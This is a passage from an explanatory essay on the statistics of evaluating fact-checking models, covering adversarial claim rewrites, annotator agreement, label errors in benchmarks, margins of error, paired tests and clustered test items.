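|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 | 20.6 |

About a third of the apparent success disappears. Mistral also loses its lead over Qwen, because more of Mistral's successes came from changing the claim. A small part of the drop may be a calculation error, since many rates in the first column fit a total of 380 claims and most in the second fit 400. Using 380 throughout would not restore Mistral's lead.

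A third is only a rough estimate of how many successes were unfair to the verifier. *AtomEval* tests whether a rewrite keeps the original claim, which is stricter than testing whether it keeps the label. For example, one rewrite took a false claim about the painter Bob Ross and added that he was a CIA operative. The method flags the addition, but the claim is still false, and a verifier that accepts it has made a real mistake. The method may be too lenient in other cases. It lowered Qwen's success rate for rewrites that leave out information only from 55.5% to 52.0%, although a vaguer version of a false claim can easily be true. Its detector was also right only 69% of the time when it flagged unrelated material.

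### Disagreement about what a rewrite means

Human checks have limits too. Wu and colleagues asked four researchers whether rewritten scientific claims kept their original meaning, and 81.8% of the judgments were "yes". The share ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for claims with one decorative word added. The sample for the two cautious styles left out rewrites that placed a hedge just before a number or comparison, so the share among all cautious rewrites is probably lower than the measured share.

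Two annotators judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 79% of these. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Since 83% of these judgments were "yes", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.25, which is low. Wu and colleagues also report a value of 0.71 for Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates.

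The two coefficients describe the same judgments. The published percentages imply that both annotators answered "yes" for 79 claims and "no" for seven, and that they split on 23. They agreed that most rewrites were faithful, but they agreed on only seven of the 30 claims that at least one of them thought had changed. The share of rewrites that changed the meaning would be 6% if both annotators must object, or 28% if one objection is enough. The most lenient annotator found a change in 5% of cases and the strictest in 33%.

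A change in a claim's meaning doesn't always make its label wrong. Under the instructions, "approximately 20%" counted as a change in meaning from "20%", but a table that shows exactly 20% supports both.

### Labels on raw claims

The published labels on raw claims also contain errors. Seo and colleagues looked for them in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Reading every example would have taken too long, so they used four language models to generate a verdict and an explanation for each one. At least one model's verdict differed from the published label in 40% of the examples. They then used three automatic checks to rate the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which left 344 examples for people to read.

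Two annotators examined each of these and concluded that 117 examples had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and the model had been wrong about the other 68. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the 1,749 examples and ambiguous ones 9.1%. One ambiguous example depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" can refer to the same football club, which the document didn't state. Others depended on rounding, such as whether 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

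Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine verifiers again. The table shows macro F1 and rank for the five that ranked highest before these changes.

| Verifier | Before | After | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
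| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, although part of its early lead could have been chance. It led o1 by 0.7 points, and a score near 73% on 1,749 examples has a margin of error of about two points.

The method of finding errors may also have favoured the large language models. Annotators saw an example only if at least one of four language models had disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label toward some language model's verdict. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in place. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and the other language models they ranked may share many of the same judgments. This selection also helps explain the very low scores on ambiguous examples, since a model had already disagreed with the label of each one.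 MiniCheck's fall is good evidence that label errors affect rankings, but weaker evidence that MiniCheck belongs in fifth place.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks. Before the search, they had discarded about 45% of the examples as unverifiable, ambiguous or copied from the document, and they had balanced the labels. The rate varied between benchmarks. In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, correcting the labels reduced the number of "not attributable" examples from 47 to 21 and raised the number of "attributable" examples from 47 to 62. GauntletScore's narrow lead on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard depends on this dataset, so a few wrong labels could reverse the order.

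### How label errors create a false gap

Suppose there are two labels, a share *e* of the published labels is wrong, and the verifier's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A verifier with true accuracy *t* gets credit when its verdict and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured score is

*m* = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*.

| Labels that are wrong | Score of a perfect verifier | True accuracy 0.90 | True accuracy 0.80 |
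|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 6.7% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 61% | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

A verifier that is right on 90% of both raw and altered claims will score 0.85 for accuracy and 0.74 for robustness if 6.7% of the raw labels and 20% of the altered labels are wrong. The apparent loss of 11 points comes entirely from the labels. Label errors can also hide a real loss if they are more common in the raw set, as can happen when testers check the altered claims by hand but use the raw labels as published.

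Label errors also shrink the measured differences between verifiers. A true lead of ten points becomes six when 20% of the labels are wrong and two when 40% are. At 61%, the error rate found in the check of flipped labels, the better verifier gets the lower score.

If testers know the label error rate *e*, they can recover a verifier's true accuracy from its measured accuracy *m* as (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). This doesn't work for the automatically flipped claims, because the check of 33 claims is consistent with any error rate from 44% to 75%. That range includes 50%, where every verifier scores 0.50 whatever its true accuracy. The formula also fails if a verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the labeler, because shared mistakes count as correct verdicts. This is a particular risk when GPT-4o both supplies the labels and is one of the verifiers.

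### Sampling error on small sets

Even with perfect labels, a score on a small set is uncertain. For *n* unrelated claims and a score of *p*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

GPT-4o mini scored 0.82 on the 78 raw FEVER 2.0 claims used by Dhole and colleagues, with a margin of error of 8.5 points. GPT-4o scored 0.83, getting one more claim right (65 versus 64).

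*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many test items a study needs to detect a given difference. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By the common formula for two separate samples, confirming a true lead as small as GPT-4o's would take about 14,000 claims per model, and detecting a drop from 0.85 to 0.80 would take about 900 claims in each set.

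Scores for individual transformation types are even less certain. A verifier that gets 16 of 20 claims right has a margin of error of about 18 points. Studies that compare many types and models will also find some differences by chance. Of Wu and colleagues' 77 comparisons, about four would have passed the usual 5% threshold even if rewriting had no effect. They adjusted for this, so their five significant changes are better evidence than five unadjusted ones would be.

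### Comparing verdicts on the same claims

The formula for separate samples ignores useful information when two verifiers judge the same claims. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of two models that score 50% and 60% on an exam. The difference is more convincing if they answered the same questions, because neither had an easier exam. A paired test uses this information by counting only the questions on which the results differ.

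The same method applies to a claim before and after alteration. With *n* pairs, of which a share *l* are lost and a share *g* gained, the margin of error for the drop in accuracy is

1.96 × √((*l* + *g* − (*l* − *g*)²) / *n*).

Suppose the verifier in the earlier example, which falls from 0.85 to 0.75, was tested on 78 pairs. If its errors on the two sets overlap as much as possible, the margin of error for the drop is 6.7 points, so the ten-point drop is probably real. If they never overlap, the margin is 13.9 points, so the drop could be chance. Treating the two sets as separate samples would give a margin of 12.5 points. Pairing therefore makes the result more precise for most changes of wording, where errors tend to overlap, but may not for negation.

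A quick version of McNemar's test divides the difference between losses and gains by the square root of their sum. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In Aditi's renaming experiment, DeepSeek's 31 losses and 60 gains give 29/√91, or 3.0, so its improvement was probably real. Qwen's 21 losses and 18 gains give 0.5, so its small decline could easily have been due to chance.

Most studies of fact verifiers don't publish these counts. On raw AVeriTeC claims, the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are consistent with 103 and 92 correct verdicts out of 117. The number of claims on which only one of them was right could be anywhere from 11 to 39, which would give a test result anywhere from 3.3 to 1.8. Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-4o's nine-point lead is statistically significant.

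### Altered claims from the same original

The 200 claims in AdvERSEM-Test come from only 20 originals. If a verifier misunderstands the evidence for one original, it may get several of the altered versions wrong, so ten versions of one claim give less information than ten unrelated claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of a question as related for this reason. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

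A common correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to comparisons between models:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *k* is the average number of altered claims per original, and *ρ* measures how strongly a verifier's results on claims from the same original are correlated. For the 199 claims scored for the trained GPT-4o mini, *k* is about 10. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 199 claims give about as much information as 71 unrelated ones. The table shows the margin of error for a score of 0.80.

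| Correlation *ρ* | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, since Dhole and colleagues don't report one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) gives a rough guide. It compares language models on research proposals, with six comparisons from each set of sources. Allowing for the shared sources widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.12. With a correlation in that range, the margin for AdvERSEM-Test would be seven to eight points.

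The correlation may also differ between kinds of change. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that works directly from the results:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, each *s* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *s̄* is their mean, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different claims from the same original. A pair with two correct or two wrong verdicts increases the standard error, while a pair with one of each reduces it. A verifier that ignores negation tends to be right on the versions of a claim that keep its label and wrong on those that flip it, so the pairs in the whole family partly offset each other. The correlation is probably higher among the label-preserving claims alone.

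With *ρ* at 0.2, GPT-4o's 32-point gap between the two kinds of change on AdvERSEM-Test has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's nine-point lead over Llama has a margin of error of about 15 points if their verdicts are treated as separate samples. The published scores are not enough to confirm that lead, though a paired comparison might.

Testers can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling whole families of claims, a method called the cluster bootstrap. *Beyond Detection* (2026) uses it for a test of defences against online manipulation that also has 20 families of related cases. Applied to AdvERSEM-Test, it would work as follows:

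1. Draw 20 originals at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats.
2. For each original drawn, include its raw version and every altered version, with the verdicts of all the models.
3. Calculate the accuracy, the robustness and any differences of interest.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw keeps all the verdicts on a claim together, so the resampling accounts for both the pairing and the shared originals. *Beyond Detection* cautions that such intervals describe variation across the families its creators wrote and don't guarantee performance in use. The same limit applies to intervals from any set of altered claims.

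Twenty families are also few for this method. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 items in which resampling whole items raised one p-value from 0.025 to 0.18, even though the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. The p-value rose because a few resamples contained almost no cases of the rare behaviour under study, which made the estimated errors unstable.

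Writing more versions of the same 20 claims would help only a little. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin for a score of 0.80 would stay above 7.8 points however many versions testers added. Using two altered versions of each of 100 originals, still 200 claims in total, would give a margin of 6.1 points.
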